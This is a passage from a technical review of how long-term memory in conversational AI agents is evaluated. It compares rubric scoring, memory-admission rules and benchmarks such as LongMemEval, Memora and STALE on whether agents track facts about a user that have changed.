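The question test is the most informative of the three measurements because it checks for the outdated entries that deletion removes. ChatGPT read the whole conversation, looked for facts about a speaker that had changed, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about them. The right option came from the new state and the wrong ones from the old state, so outdated entries left in the memory would make a wrong answer more likely. ChatGPT then answered from the memory alone and had to cite the sentences it relied on.

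A question about Ana might offer "cycles to work" and "has a broken leg and cannot cycle" as options. A memory that contained only "cycles to work" would lead the model to the wrong one, and an empty memory would favor neither. The model could choose a fourth option, "no answer", but it was instructed to try hard to infer an answer first. It could therefore guess correctly among the other three options, which narrows the accuracy gap between a good memory and an empty one. Kim and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart, without numbers, so it is hard to tell how far the rival fell short.

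They also tested whether better memories lead to better replies. ChatGPT judged each pair of replies 19 times, and the majority decided which was better. It compared the replies separately on consistency with past sessions and on memorability, meaning correct recall of past events. The table, from the March version, gives the percentage of comparisons that CREEM won, out of about 250 replies per dataset.

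| CREEM compared with | Conversation Chronicles: consistency | Memorability | Multi-Session Chat: consistency | Memorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumMem | 75% | 71% | 68% | 61% |
| ReBot | 61% | 48% | 64% | 61% |
| CREEM without removing old entries | 64% | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| CREEM without blending before the reply | 54% | 48% | 64% | 59% |

With 250 replies, anything between about 44% and 56% could be chance, so three of the sixteen results show no difference. The third row is the cleanest evidence for removing old entries, since the same model wrote the memories and the replies on both sides. Bae and colleagues' crowdworkers had noticed no difference in consistency when a chatbot updated its memory, but the judgments of ChatGPT, which was given the past sessions and told to look for contradictions with them, did show one.

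### What raises and lowers each score

A developer who trains or tunes a system on these criteria will find the easiest way to raise its scores. If the definitions are taken literally, some changes that make a memory worse will raise its scores.

| Criterion | Adding trivial details | Wording entries vaguely | Deleting doubtful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Little effect | Falls | Falls if the change itself is lost |
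| Consistency | Little effect | Rises | Rises |
| Sophistication | Falls | May rise | Little effect |
| Relevance | Little effect if they concern the user | Little effect | Little effect |
| Concreteness | Rises | Falls | Falls if precise entries go |
| Diversity | Rises | May fall | Falls |

Vague entries make a memory more consistent because they contradict little. "Has ties to Ireland", for example, agrees with both Cork and Dublin. Concreteness is the main safeguard against vagueness, and diversity is the main safeguard against deletion. Both criteria should therefore trade off against consistency, and GPT-CareCall's scores fit that expectation.

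There is no similar safeguard against padding. Kim and colleagues dropped conciseness, the criterion meant to catch it, so a system could add Ana's shoe size and what she had for lunch last week and score higher on concreteness and diversity. It might lose a little on relevance, since an entry should contribute to the conversation, but a judge who sees that every detail is about Ana could easily justify full marks.

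Sophistication conflicts with concreteness and accuracy. An entry can go beyond what was said in a conversation only by adding an inference, which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues seem to have moved away from sophistication. In March they told ChatGPT to write "high-level insights" about the speaker, and in April they told it to extract "detailed information" and reflect past memories in it.

Only the definition of integration mentions accuracy, and only for changes. The judge could compare every claim with the dialogue, but the other five definitions don't require it. The judge also can't check whether an entry matches the user's current life, because it knows only what the user said.

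The example that Kim and colleagues chose to illustrate their system, CREEM, contains an error that these criteria could miss. In a conversation about hair dye, Speaker B tells Speaker A, "I bet your grandkids were thrilled", and Speaker A answers that the youngest did a good job with the dye. CREEM's memory records that Speaker B values the opinions of "their grandkids", although the grandchildren are Speaker A's. It also records that Speaker B would like to dye their hair grey, but the reply that ChatGPT then wrote for Speaker B attributes this wish to Speaker A. A judge could still give the memory high marks on most of the six criteria, because it contains no contradiction, is specific, and goes beyond the literal words.

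ReBot, which keeps one memory for both speakers, also seems to have merged them in this conversation. In its entry, a retired librarian leaves for spring break because of her mother's new car. ReBot averaged 4.23 for relevance on this dataset.

### One model in every role

ChatGPT wrote CREEM's memories and the replies. It also rated the memories, compared the replies, wrote the questions about changed facts and answered them. Kim and colleagues report no human rating of any of this.

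The overlap matters most in the comparisons with SumMem and ReBot, where ChatGPT judged its own prose against that of other models, and less in the comparison with GPT-CareCall if ChatGPT also wrote that system's memories, as the name suggests. The question test has a different weakness. If ChatGPT overlooks a change in the conversation, it may neither store the change in memory nor write a question about it, and the test would not detect the omission. Errors of interpretation can also go undetected, because a model that mistakes Ana's lease for a move when it writes the memory may do so again when it writes the answer key.

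For the later paper *Mixed-Session Conversation with Egocentric Memory* (2024), annotators marked each of about 6,600 memory sentences pass or fail on whether it accurately retained the conversation. The six criteria lack this check, which a person can make on a single entry without weighing style. Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat their human raters' comparison, and it preferred the rewritten memories in 81% of cases, close to the raters' 76%. This suggests that such a judge picks the right winner overall, though it does not show that the two agreed case by case.

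*EvalMem* (2026) compares its judge with people case by case, but on answers rather than memories. Three trained annotators marked answers as correct or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, matched their final label 96.7% of the time. The few kinds of disagreement included long answers that contained both the right value and outdated details. The same level of agreement cannot be assumed for CREEM's scores, because it is much easier to judge whether an answer is correct than to rate "sophistication" from 1 to 5.

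### How later papers judge a memory

Later benchmarks mostly replace open criteria with a list of what the memory should contain. The judge for *RealMem* (2026) goes through the reference memories one at a time and checks whether any retrieved memory has the same meaning. The score is a fraction:

memory recall = reference memories covered / all reference memories

If four reference entries bear on Ana's commute and the system retrieves three of them, it scores 0.75. A second score, from 0 to 2, rates how helpful the retrieved memories are. *CloneMem* (2026) uses the same two measures and adds a pass-or-fail test, in which an answer fails if it contradicts the reference memory or contains anything the evidence does not support. *Agentic Memory* (2026) compares stored facts with the expected ones and has the judge consider their relevance, though it does this on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge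 questions. Uddin and colleagues judge replies using lists that follow the same idea.

Scoring a memory against a reference list penalizes deletion, because a missing entry lowers the score no matter how tidy the rest is. It also penalizes vague entries, since "has ties to Ireland" does not mean the same as "born in Cork". Padding can still go unpenalized if recall is the only measure, because a system that retrieves everything covers every entry on the list. Someone also has to write the list, which is easy for scripted conversations but very hard for a real user's history.

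Where no list is available, researchers still write rubrics and adapt the criteria to the task. *LiveMACE* (2026) evaluates the notes of an agent that trades on financial markets. Three judge models score each note from 0 to 5 on whether its rule applies to future situations, how complete its reasoning is, and whether it covers something the other notes do not. The last criterion resembles diversity. The first is nearly the opposite of concreteness, because a good trading note leaves out specific dates and prices. In memories about a user, the date often determines which fact is current, so a rubric that suits one kind of memory can be wrong for another.

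*MemCollab* (2026), which also concerns notes for solving tasks, adds the criterion that CREEM lacks. Its judge picks the more helpful of two memories by weighing relevance, correctness, actionability, generalisation and safety. The researchers shuffled the order of the memories to stop the judge favouring whichever came first. Memories from their method won 72% of the time, and the baseline's won 24%. Because the judge gives a single verdict, these win rates don't show how much correctness contributed.

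The prompt in *Uni-Mem* (2026) goes furthest in keeping memories separate. It requires each memory to cover one event, preference, decision or relationship, usually in 15 to 80 words, and forbids merging different events or dates. The stated reason is that a memory spanning several dates is hard to retrieve and its single timestamp is wrong for most of its content. The model must also replace "on Monday" with a calendar date.

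CREEM's criteria apply to the memory as a whole, so separate, dated entries about Ana's lease, her move and her new commute could in principle score well on integration, but a judge looking for connections across sessions will find them more easily in one blended paragraph. Blending helps when someone reads the memory from top to bottom, while separate entries work better when software fetches only a few at a time.

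### DyadMem's four rules for admission

CREEM's criteria assess a finished memory. *DyadMem*, the October 2026 benchmark, instead has rules that decide whether a statement should enter the memory at all. They are part of the instructions for extracting its reference memories. Records of particular events are exempt, but a candidate for any lasting type of entry, such as a fact or a trait of the user, must meet four conditions:

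- **Explicitness.** The message itself states or confirms the information, and it is not a guess or a weak inference by the agent.
- **Correct subject.** The entry is about the person or thing that the statement was about.
- **Future value.** Recalling it in a later session would change an answer, a decision or an action.
- **Irreplaceability.** The system could not cheaply recover it from public knowledge, documents or live tools.

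The table applies the rules to possible entries about Ana. The sister and the request for a short reply are additions to her story.

| Candidate entry | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|
| "Drinks tea at home" | None |
| "Enjoys a fresh start" | Explicitness, since she never said so |
| "Lives in Bristol", based on the lease | Explicitness |
| "Born in Galway", when Ana said this of her sister | Correct subject |
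| "Wants this reply in two lines" | Future value |
| "Leeds is in Yorkshire" | Irreplaceability |
| "Born in Dublin" | None |

Explicitness and sophistication are nearly opposites. DyadMem would reject an entry that scores high on sophistication for going beyond what the user said. Its instructions also forbid changing "plans to do" to "has done" or recording a remark such as "my boss is a vampire" as a fact about the boss. These rules would remove most of the sentences in the second memory of Ana, and the correct-subject rule covers the mistake about the grandchildren in CREEM's example.

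Ana's second birthplace passes the rules because she said it, about herself, and it could matter for a form. The rules test whether an entry is faithful to the conversation, not whether it is true or conflicts with older entries. The model is instructed to extract what each message expresses, even if it repeats or changes earlier information, and to leave the reconciling to a later step. The agent can therefore still ask Ana about the conflict.

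Nine human annotators checked 4,000 generated conversation histories against the dialogue and kept 3,065. When models had to extract memories from these sessions, the 16 open-weight models found an average of 15% of the reference entries, and 54% of the entries they wrote matched the reference. For the four proprietary models, the figures were 18% and 61%. Some of the shortfall may come from differences over what is worth keeping, but a typical model's final memory held about 75 entries and the reference about 324, so missing entries are a bigger problem than unnecessary ones.

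The models did worse still at deleting entries, even when given the correct earlier memory. On average, 84% of the deletions by open-weight models and 78% of those by proprietary models were wrong. CREEM's removal step relies on the same kind of decision by a 2024 model, so its high rate of deletions is not evidence that they are accurate. A criterion such as consistency, which rises when conflicting entries are removed, would also reward many of these mistakes.

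Fixed rules give a yes or a no, whereas Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, compute a score. Their system, A-MAC, rates a candidate entry m from 0 to 1 on five factors and adds them up with weights:

S(m) = w₁U(m) + w₂C(m) + w₃N(m) + w₄R(m) + w₅T(m)

U is future usefulness, as rated by a language model. C is confidence, measured by how closely the candidate's wording follows something in the conversation. N is novelty, which falls as the candidate resembles an entry already stored. R is recency, which halves about every 69 hours. T is a value for the type of information, higher for preferences and identity than for passing states. The weights add up to 1, and the system admits the candidate if S reaches a threshold. It learns the weights and the threshold from labelled examples.

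Usefulness corresponds to DyadMem's future value. Confidence corresponds only roughly to explicitness, because a false statement can share most of its words with a true one, as with Ana's tea and coffee at work. Adding the factors together also lets high scores on other factors offset a candidate's poor support in the conversation, whereas DyadMem's rules exclude any candidate that fails one condition.

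On 225 test items from LoCoMo conversations, A-MAC reached an F1 of 0.583, against 0.541 for the best earlier system. It admitted 97% of the entries worth keeping, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping. Removing the type of information from the score lowered F1 by 0.107, while removing any other factor lowered it by at most 0.028. Removing confidence, which checks a statement's wording against the transcript, lowered it by 0.015. Knowing that a statement is a lasting preference rather than a mood was therefore much more useful than checking its wording, at least with a check this crude.

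In *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, a language model gives a message a single score for how valuable it would be in future conversations. Specific facts, preferences, plans and significant emotional moments score high, while acknowledgements and filler score low. "Born in Dublin" would score well here too. The score then serves as a reward in training the part of the system that plans what to store.

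All of these methods decide once, when the information arrives. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) delays the decision until the user asks something. A language model labels each retrieved memory by its kind, whom it is about, its certainty and its temporal status. It also judges whether the question concerns the user, a third party or the world, and whether it calls for a fact, a recommendation, a plan or support. Ordinary code uses these labels to decide which memories to include in the model's input and how to present them, for instance as a constraint to follow or as uncertain background. The code could present Ana's broken leg as a constraint when she plans her commute and omit it from a conversation about coffee. It could present her two birthplaces as uncertain.

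## Testing whether answers reflect the user's current facts

Users judge an agent's memory mainly by its replies, and an agent can base a reply on the wrong entry even when its memory store is well kept. Benchmarks for replies share a basic procedure in which researchers write past sessions for an invented user, the system under test reads them and answers questions, and a judge marks the answers. How well a benchmark tests for outdated facts depends mostly on whether anything about the user changes during the history and how the judge marks an answer that contains both the old fact and the new one.

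### LoCoMo tests recall of facts that stay true

No question in LoCoMo (2024) depends on a fact that has changed. The questions cover details from one or more sessions, dates, general knowledge, and things the speakers never mentioned. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises LoCoMo for leaving out updated information about the user. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions draw on no more than two earlier sessions.

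A system that records facts accurately but never revises them can get full marks on LoCoMo. The conversations are also short enough for a current model to read whole. In *HEAMS*, a framework that runs different memory systems with the same agent, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) found that the agent answered 93.8% of the questions correctly with the conversation in its context window, compared with 89.4% for the best of the four memory systems they tested. A system that does badly on LoCoMo will probably struggle with changing facts too, but a high score is not evidence that it can handle them.

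### LongMemEval adds facts that change

LongMemEval has 78 questions about facts that a later session updates. A language model wrote a paragraph about an invented user's life and proposed questions with answers. Human experts kept about 5% of the proposals, rewrote most of those, and split each answer into the statements needed to work it out. For each statement, a model then simulated a session in which the user reveals it in passing. A user who has bought a car, for example, asks for help with car insurance. The experts edited about 70% of these sessions and placed all of them among unrelated ones, for a total of about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one.

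In one example, a user says in one session that they took a family trip to Hawaii last month, and in a later session that they took one to Paris last week. The question is where the user went on their most recent family trip. A system that retrieves only the Hawaii session will get it wrong.

For knowledge-update questions, LongMemEval's judge, GPT-4o, accepts an answer that contains earlier information as long as the updated answer is the required one. Experts agreed with its verdicts on all 60 knowledge-update answers they checked. The rule allows answers like "Paris, and Hawaii the month before", which is correct and may be helpful. But a lenient judge could also accept "You live in Leeds and Bristol" from an agent that does not know which is current. LongMemEval can therefore show that a system has found the new fact without showing that it has stopped relying on the old one.

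In August 2024, Wu and colleagues manually tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, both running GPT-4o, on 97 questions with histories of only three to six sessions. ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly, while GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it could read the full history. On the 24 knowledge-update questions, ChatGPT scored 83% and Coze scored 21%. Coze often failed to record facts that users revealed indirectly. ChatGPT recorded them immediately but often altered them later as it compressed its notes.

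Later scores come from different answering models and judges, so the table shows roughly where systems stand, not an exact ranking.

| Tested by | System | Model that answers | Knowledge-update questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Letta | gpt-5.6-luna | 64.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | CogMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% |
| Goel and colleagues | HippoRAG 2 | gpt-5.6-luna | 74.4% |
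| Goel and colleagues | Recent history, unprocessed | gpt-5.6-luna | 76.9% |
| Goel and colleagues | MilaMem | gpt-5.6-luna | 82.1% |
| Mem0 | Mem0, April 2026 version | Not comparable | 93.6% |

CogMem, described in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stores a person's claims separately from plain facts and events. When the person later makes a conflicting claim, CogMem keeps all the claims and marks them as current, superseded or conflicting. Without the separate claims, its accuracy on knowledge updates fell to 56.7%. That percentage does not match a whole number of correct answers to the 78 questions, so the researchers must have calculated it some other way, and the size of the drop is uncertain.

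MilaMem, a prototype that Goel and colleagues built for their experiments, also keeps outdated entries. If a search matches one, the system can return the entry that replaced it, so a question worded like the old fact can still lead to the new one.

LongMemEval still separates weak systems from strong ones, but only coarsely. With 78 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score from 71% to 89%. MilaMem's six-question lead over HippoRAG 2 may be due to chance, but its fourteen-question lead over Letta probably is not. Mem0 missed only five questions, which leaves little room for improvement.

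The unprocessed-history baseline, which gives the model the most recent part of the history that fits a fixed token limit, did surprisingly well on knowledge updates. It correctly answered only 51.0% of all LongMemEval questions and 33.8% of those that combine several sessions. In knowledge updates the newest statement is the right one, so a method that discards the oldest text has an advantage. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect a preference for recent text more than an understanding that a fact has changed.

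### Memora's simulated histories

Uddin and colleagues built Memora, an April 2026 benchmark, to test memory of facts that change repeatedly over weeks or months. They started with ten invented professionals, such as software engineers and executives, each with preferences, activities and goals. A simulator sets when the user mentions, changes or withdraws each item. It also records the complete state of the user's memory before and after every session, and the correct answers come from this record.

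Language models then write the conversations. Three models check that each conversation expresses the intended change and adds nothing else, and it is rewritten unless all three agree. People also check 5% of each user's conversations, and a single inconsistency is enough to reject the whole batch.

| Per simulated user, on average | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
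| Items added, changed or deleted | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Earlier sessions that a question draws on | 5.3 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Changes and deletions before a question | 2.7 | 8.8 | 14.8 |

By the same count, a LongMemEval question draws on 1.9 sessions and involves two changes. Memora is much more demanding, partly because its users are unusually talkative, holding about 22 sessions a day of about sixteen turns each. Uddin and colleagues regard Memora as a lower bound on the difficulty of real use, since real people also contradict themselves and leave changes unstated. However, a user who opens the agent twice a day would give it far fewer facts to keep track of over three months.

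The 600 questions cover three tasks. Remembering questions require stored information, such as a to-do list or a document that the user has revised over several sessions. Reasoning questions require a calculation or judgment based on several entries, such as working out how much of the grocery budget remains. Recommending questions require suggestions that fit the user's present tastes.

### A score that subtracts for outdated facts

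Each Memora question comes with a list of required facts and a list of outdated or deleted ones. Three language models vote on every item in both lists, and their majority verdict agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. Uddin and colleagues combine the verdicts into a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA, memory presence accuracy, is the fraction of required facts that the reply includes. FAA, forgetting absence accuracy, is the fraction of outdated facts that it leaves out, so 1 − FAA is the fraction that it wrongly mentions. The weight λ is the share of outdated facts among all the items on the two lists:

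λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

N_presence is the number of required facts and N_forget the number of outdated ones. The maximum with zero stops a score from becoming negative.

Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her weekly routine, and the lists contain four required facts and two outdated ones. The agent gives three required facts and one outdated one. MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 2/6, or 0.33. The score is 0.75 − 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.58, compared with 0.75 without the penalty for outdated facts.

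The penalty simplifies to the number of outdated facts mentioned divided by the total number of items on both lists. In Ana's case, each outdated fact lowers the score by 1/6, while each required fact raises it by 1/4. An outdated fact always lowers the score by less than a required fact raises it. An agent that recited all six facts would score 0.67, and one that gave two current facts and nothing outdated would score 0.50. Agents therefore lose points for careless use of old facts, but they still score better by saying too much than by saying too little.

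The difference from LongMemEval is clearest when a question involves one required fact and one outdated fact. For example, if Ana has moved to Bristol and asks where she lives, the required fact is that she lives in Bristol and the outdated fact is her previous home.

| Reply | LongMemEval's rule | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bristol" | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Bristol, and Leeds before that" | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
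| "Leeds" | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score in the second row holds only if the judges count any mention of Leeds as a failure to leave it out. In that case, FAMA halves the score of an accurate reply with clear dates. FAMA also fails to distinguish a confident wrong address from an admission of ignorance. Both score zero in the last two rows, although the wrong address could send a parcel to Leeds.

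### What Memora found

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the history as fitted into their context windows: Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested six systems that store and retrieve entries: A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, Memobase, MemoryOS and Nemori. All six used the older GPT-4o-mini to write answers. The table gives average FAMA scores out of 100, with the models' optional reasoning step turned off.

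| Task | Systems | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Models reading the history | 24.8 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| Remembering | Memory systems | 57.3 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Recommending | Models reading the history | 48.4 | 46.6 | 49.7 |
| Recommending | Memory systems | 53.5 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | Models reading the history | 6.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning | Memory systems | 17.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

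Memory systems recalled much more than the models did, even though they used a weaker model to answer, but their advantage shrank as the histories grew. The models' recommendation scores stayed steady, probably because many suggestions are acceptable and a model can guess a person's tastes from a partial history. All the systems did poorly on reasoning, and GPT-5.2 scored zero on the one-month histories with or without its reasoning step.

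Uddin and colleagues measured reliance on outdated facts by comparing FAMA with memory presence accuracy alone, adding up the scores for the three tasks for a maximum of 300. For memory systems, the penalty for outdated facts grew from 18.2 points on weekly histories to 29.5 on quarterly ones, or from about 6 points per task to 10. The systems also recalled fewer of the required facts on quarterly histories, so the penalty rose from about an eighth of their score before the penalty to more than a quarter.

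For the models that read the history directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. The researchers do not attribute the drop to better judgment, because a quarter's history far exceeds the context window and the models cannot repeat outdated facts they never see.

The growing penalty for memory systems does not by itself show that they become worse at forgetting. Longer histories contain more outdated facts, and a question with more outdated facts on its list has a larger λ and so a larger possible penalty. A system that repeated the same proportion of outdated facts in every history could still lose more points on the longer ones. Either way, users get more replies that contain outdated facts.

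The penalty for outdated facts can also change which system scores highest. On the one-month histories, MemoryOS and A-Mem beat Nemori on presence alone, with 112.8 and 112.0 points against 105.4. Nemori moved ahead after the penalty because it lost only 15.4 points, while the others lost 28.4 and 29.5.

Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system on each task. Outdated facts caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For example, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 remembering errors and all 25 reasoning errors, including a reply that a user was "within budget" when the question called for the amount left. Low FAMA scores on those two tasks are therefore mostly evidence of poor recall, and the recommending task provides the most evidence about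 outdated facts.

### STALE's three kinds of question

In Memora, the user states each change explicitly, and the questions seldom contain a trap. Chao and colleagues removed both aids in STALE, published in May 2026. Each of its 400 scenarios contains one implicit conflict, in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue but the user doesn't point out the change.

A language model first picks an attribute of an invented user and writes a remark that establishes its value. A component called the "Logic Attacker" then writes a later remark that rules the value out without mentioning it. A judge model rejects pairs that are implausible, do not conflict or make the conflict obvious. Each remark in an accepted pair becomes a full session, and the two sessions go into a history of up to 150,000 tokens, among unrelated sessions from LongMemEval.

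Every scenario has three questions. For a user who cycled to work and has since broken a leg, they could be the following.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact ("state resolution") | Does the user still commute by bicycle? | Recognises that the fact no longer holds |
| Question with an outdated premise ("premise resistance") | Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? | Rejects the premise and mentions the injury |
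| Open request ("implicit policy adaptation") | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Plans around the injury without a prompt |

The researchers asked each question separately so that one could not give away the answer to another. They used Gemini-3.1-flash-lite to judge the replies, and its judgments matched people's 95.8% of the time.

The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The table shows results for some of the systems, in percentages. "Same" marks co-referential conflicts, where both remarks concern one attribute, and "related" marks propagated conflicts.

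| System | Direct: same | Direct: related | Premise: same | Premise: related | Open: same | Open: related | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
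| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

The memory systems in the last four rows all used GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o-mini reading the history directly. Only LightMem and CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, did better than the plain model. The plain model had a small advantage because the researchers cut unrelated sessions from histories too long for its context window, always keeping the two that mattered.

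A model may recognise that a fact is out of date and still use it in an answer. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the changes to a single attribute when asked directly, but took only 39% into account when answering open requests. Gemini-3.1-pro scored 16 to 23 points lower, depending on the kind of question, when the change worked through a related attribute.

Most systems scored close to zero on questions with outdated premises, and Gemini-3.1-pro scored 30%, compared with 92% on direct questions. One could defend accepting the premise, because the question comes after the injury and states that the user rides every day. If Ana wrote "since I'm cycling every day", she might well have recovered, and she knows better than the agent. A good reply would then mention the injury and check whether she has recovered, and it should pass because it shows awareness of the change. A model that draws up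 a maintenance plan without mentioning the broken leg fails whether or not she has recovered.

### CUPMem decides when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to settle which facts are current when a new session arrives, before any question comes up. Its store has a fixed set of life domains, each divided into slots such as health or commuting. After each session, a language model extracts the changes that the session implies, written Δₜ, and the system gathers the old entries that those changes might affect:

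Cₜ = {i ∈ Aₜ₋₁ : zᵢ ∈ Direct(Δₜ) ∪ Affected(Δₜ, Ω)} ∪ Globalₖ(Δₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

Aₜ₋₁ is the set of active entries before session t, zᵢ is the slot of entry i, and Ω is the scheme of domains and slots. Direct selects the slots that the session changes directly, and Affected selects the slots that those changes could affect indirectly. Globalₖ adds k entries from anywhere in the store, in case relevant entries fall outside those slots.

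When Ana breaks her leg, Direct gives the slot for her health. Affected should add the slots for commuting and exercise, which brings in "cycles to work" even though that phrase does not resemble "has broken a leg".

A language model then decides whether to keep each gathered entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or declare the present value unknown. When the user asks a question, the answering model treats active entries as current and stale ones as history. If the present value is unknown, the system prevents the model from using the old one as a default. If a question assumes a fact that the system has retired, the system blocks that premise and gathers the current facts instead.

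With the same GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Of the 59 points gained, about 26 came from questions with outdated premises, 23 from direct questions and 10 from open requests. CUPMem remained well behind Gemini-3.1-pro on open requests, scoring 32% against 71% for changes to the same attribute. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) attributes these failures to the step where the model writes its reply, after the memory has been updated. It proposes that a model audit a draft reply by listing the premises the draft relies on and labelling each as valid, stale or unknown according to the memory. A draft plan that has Ana cycling on Monday would rest on a stale premise, and the system could correct the plan before she saw it.

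CUPMem's scores on outdated premises also need some caution. The researchers guarded against simple tailoring by fixing its slots before the evaluation and designing them separately from the benchmark's topics. But every STALE scenario contains a conflict, so the benchmark never penalises a system for rejecting a premise that is still true. An agent that questioned on every request whether the facts had changed could score well but be exhausting to use. A fairer test would include users whose circumstances had stayed the same.

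### Newer results on STALE

The newest model in Chao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and later models may do much better. In September, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2% as STALE's best model result. It also argues that a model's reliance on stale memory varies with its size, but not always in the same direction. The two Qwen models in STALE only partly fit this claim, since the larger one did better in every column.

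In November, Goel and colleagues ran STALE using gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. The agent got 69.8% right when it had the recent history in its context window.

| Memory given to gpt-5.6-luna | Direct question | Outdated premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% | 10.6% |
| Recent history, unprocessed | 71.5% | 67.5% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
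| HippoRAG 2 | 59.3% | 42.3% | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem | 53.3% | 43.0% | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| Letta | 35.8% | 20.5% | 53.0% | 36.4% |

These figures do not show how much the models improved between March and November, because Goel and colleagues changed the test. They asked the agent all three questions in one conversation, whereas Chao and colleagues asked them separately. An agent that has already concluded that the user no longer cycles can therefore see that answer when the next question presupposes cycling. This probably explains much of the jump in scores on questions with outdated premises. Goel and colleagues also switched to a smaller judge model with new instructions, and nobody compared its verdicts with those of people.

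The new version is lenient. The agent without memory had no information about the user beyond what the questions revealed, yet it passed about 24% of the open requests, presumably because a generic commute plan often avoids the outdated habit by accident. Scores for open requests should therefore be compared with this baseline, which makes MilaMem's 72% less impressive than it looks.

The comparison between memory systems within the experiment is more useful because the agent and judge stayed the same. All the memory systems did worse than giving the agent the unprocessed history, though that used about 238,000 tokens per question, compared with about 7,000 for MilaMem. HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem retrieved at least some of the relevant evidence for more than 99% of the questions, but the agent still got over 40% of them wrong.

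### Longer histories and stricter judges

Simply showing the model the history loses its advantage when the history is long enough. Goel and colleagues also ran BEAM, whose knowledge-update questions come with histories of different lengths.

| Knowledge updates in BEAM | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history, unprocessed | 55.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Letta | 37.5% | 34.3% | 42.9% |
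| HippoRAG 2 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| MilaMem | 67.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% |

The baseline kept about 120,000 tokens, so at a million tokens it no longer had most of the updates. HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem performed much better. All of the systems did worse on statements that contradict each other. At a million tokens, HippoRAG 2 resolved 37.1% of the contradictions, MilaMem 31.4% and Letta 30.0%.

Another of their tests is stricter than LongMemEval or Memora. It uses 100 histories from the MEME benchmark, in which some facts depend on others. For example, if Ana always joins the gym nearest her office, a new office means a new gym. In the last session, the user changes one fact and asks the agent to forget a different one. The agent answers the same questions before and after this session, and succeeds only if it is right both times. Without the first check, an agent that never knew a fact would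 get credit for forgetting it, as when an agent with no memory passed 94 of the 100 deletion questions after the last session.

For facts that depend on the changed one, the judge accepts only the new value, so replies that hedge or give both the old and new values fail. Before the change, agents with a memory system or the unprocessed history answered between 73% and 95% of these questions correctly, but at most 3.7% of the answers were right both before and after it. The strict rule explains part of this low score, as does the procedure, because the agent stores its own earlier answers, which restate the old fact just before the user changes it. Still, the result agrees with STALE's main finding that systems seldom update the facts that follow from a changed one.

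When asked to forget facts, MilaMem removed 47% of them and Letta removed 19%. Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 removed none, partly because the connection Goel and colleagues built to Mem0 did not include its delete function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text.

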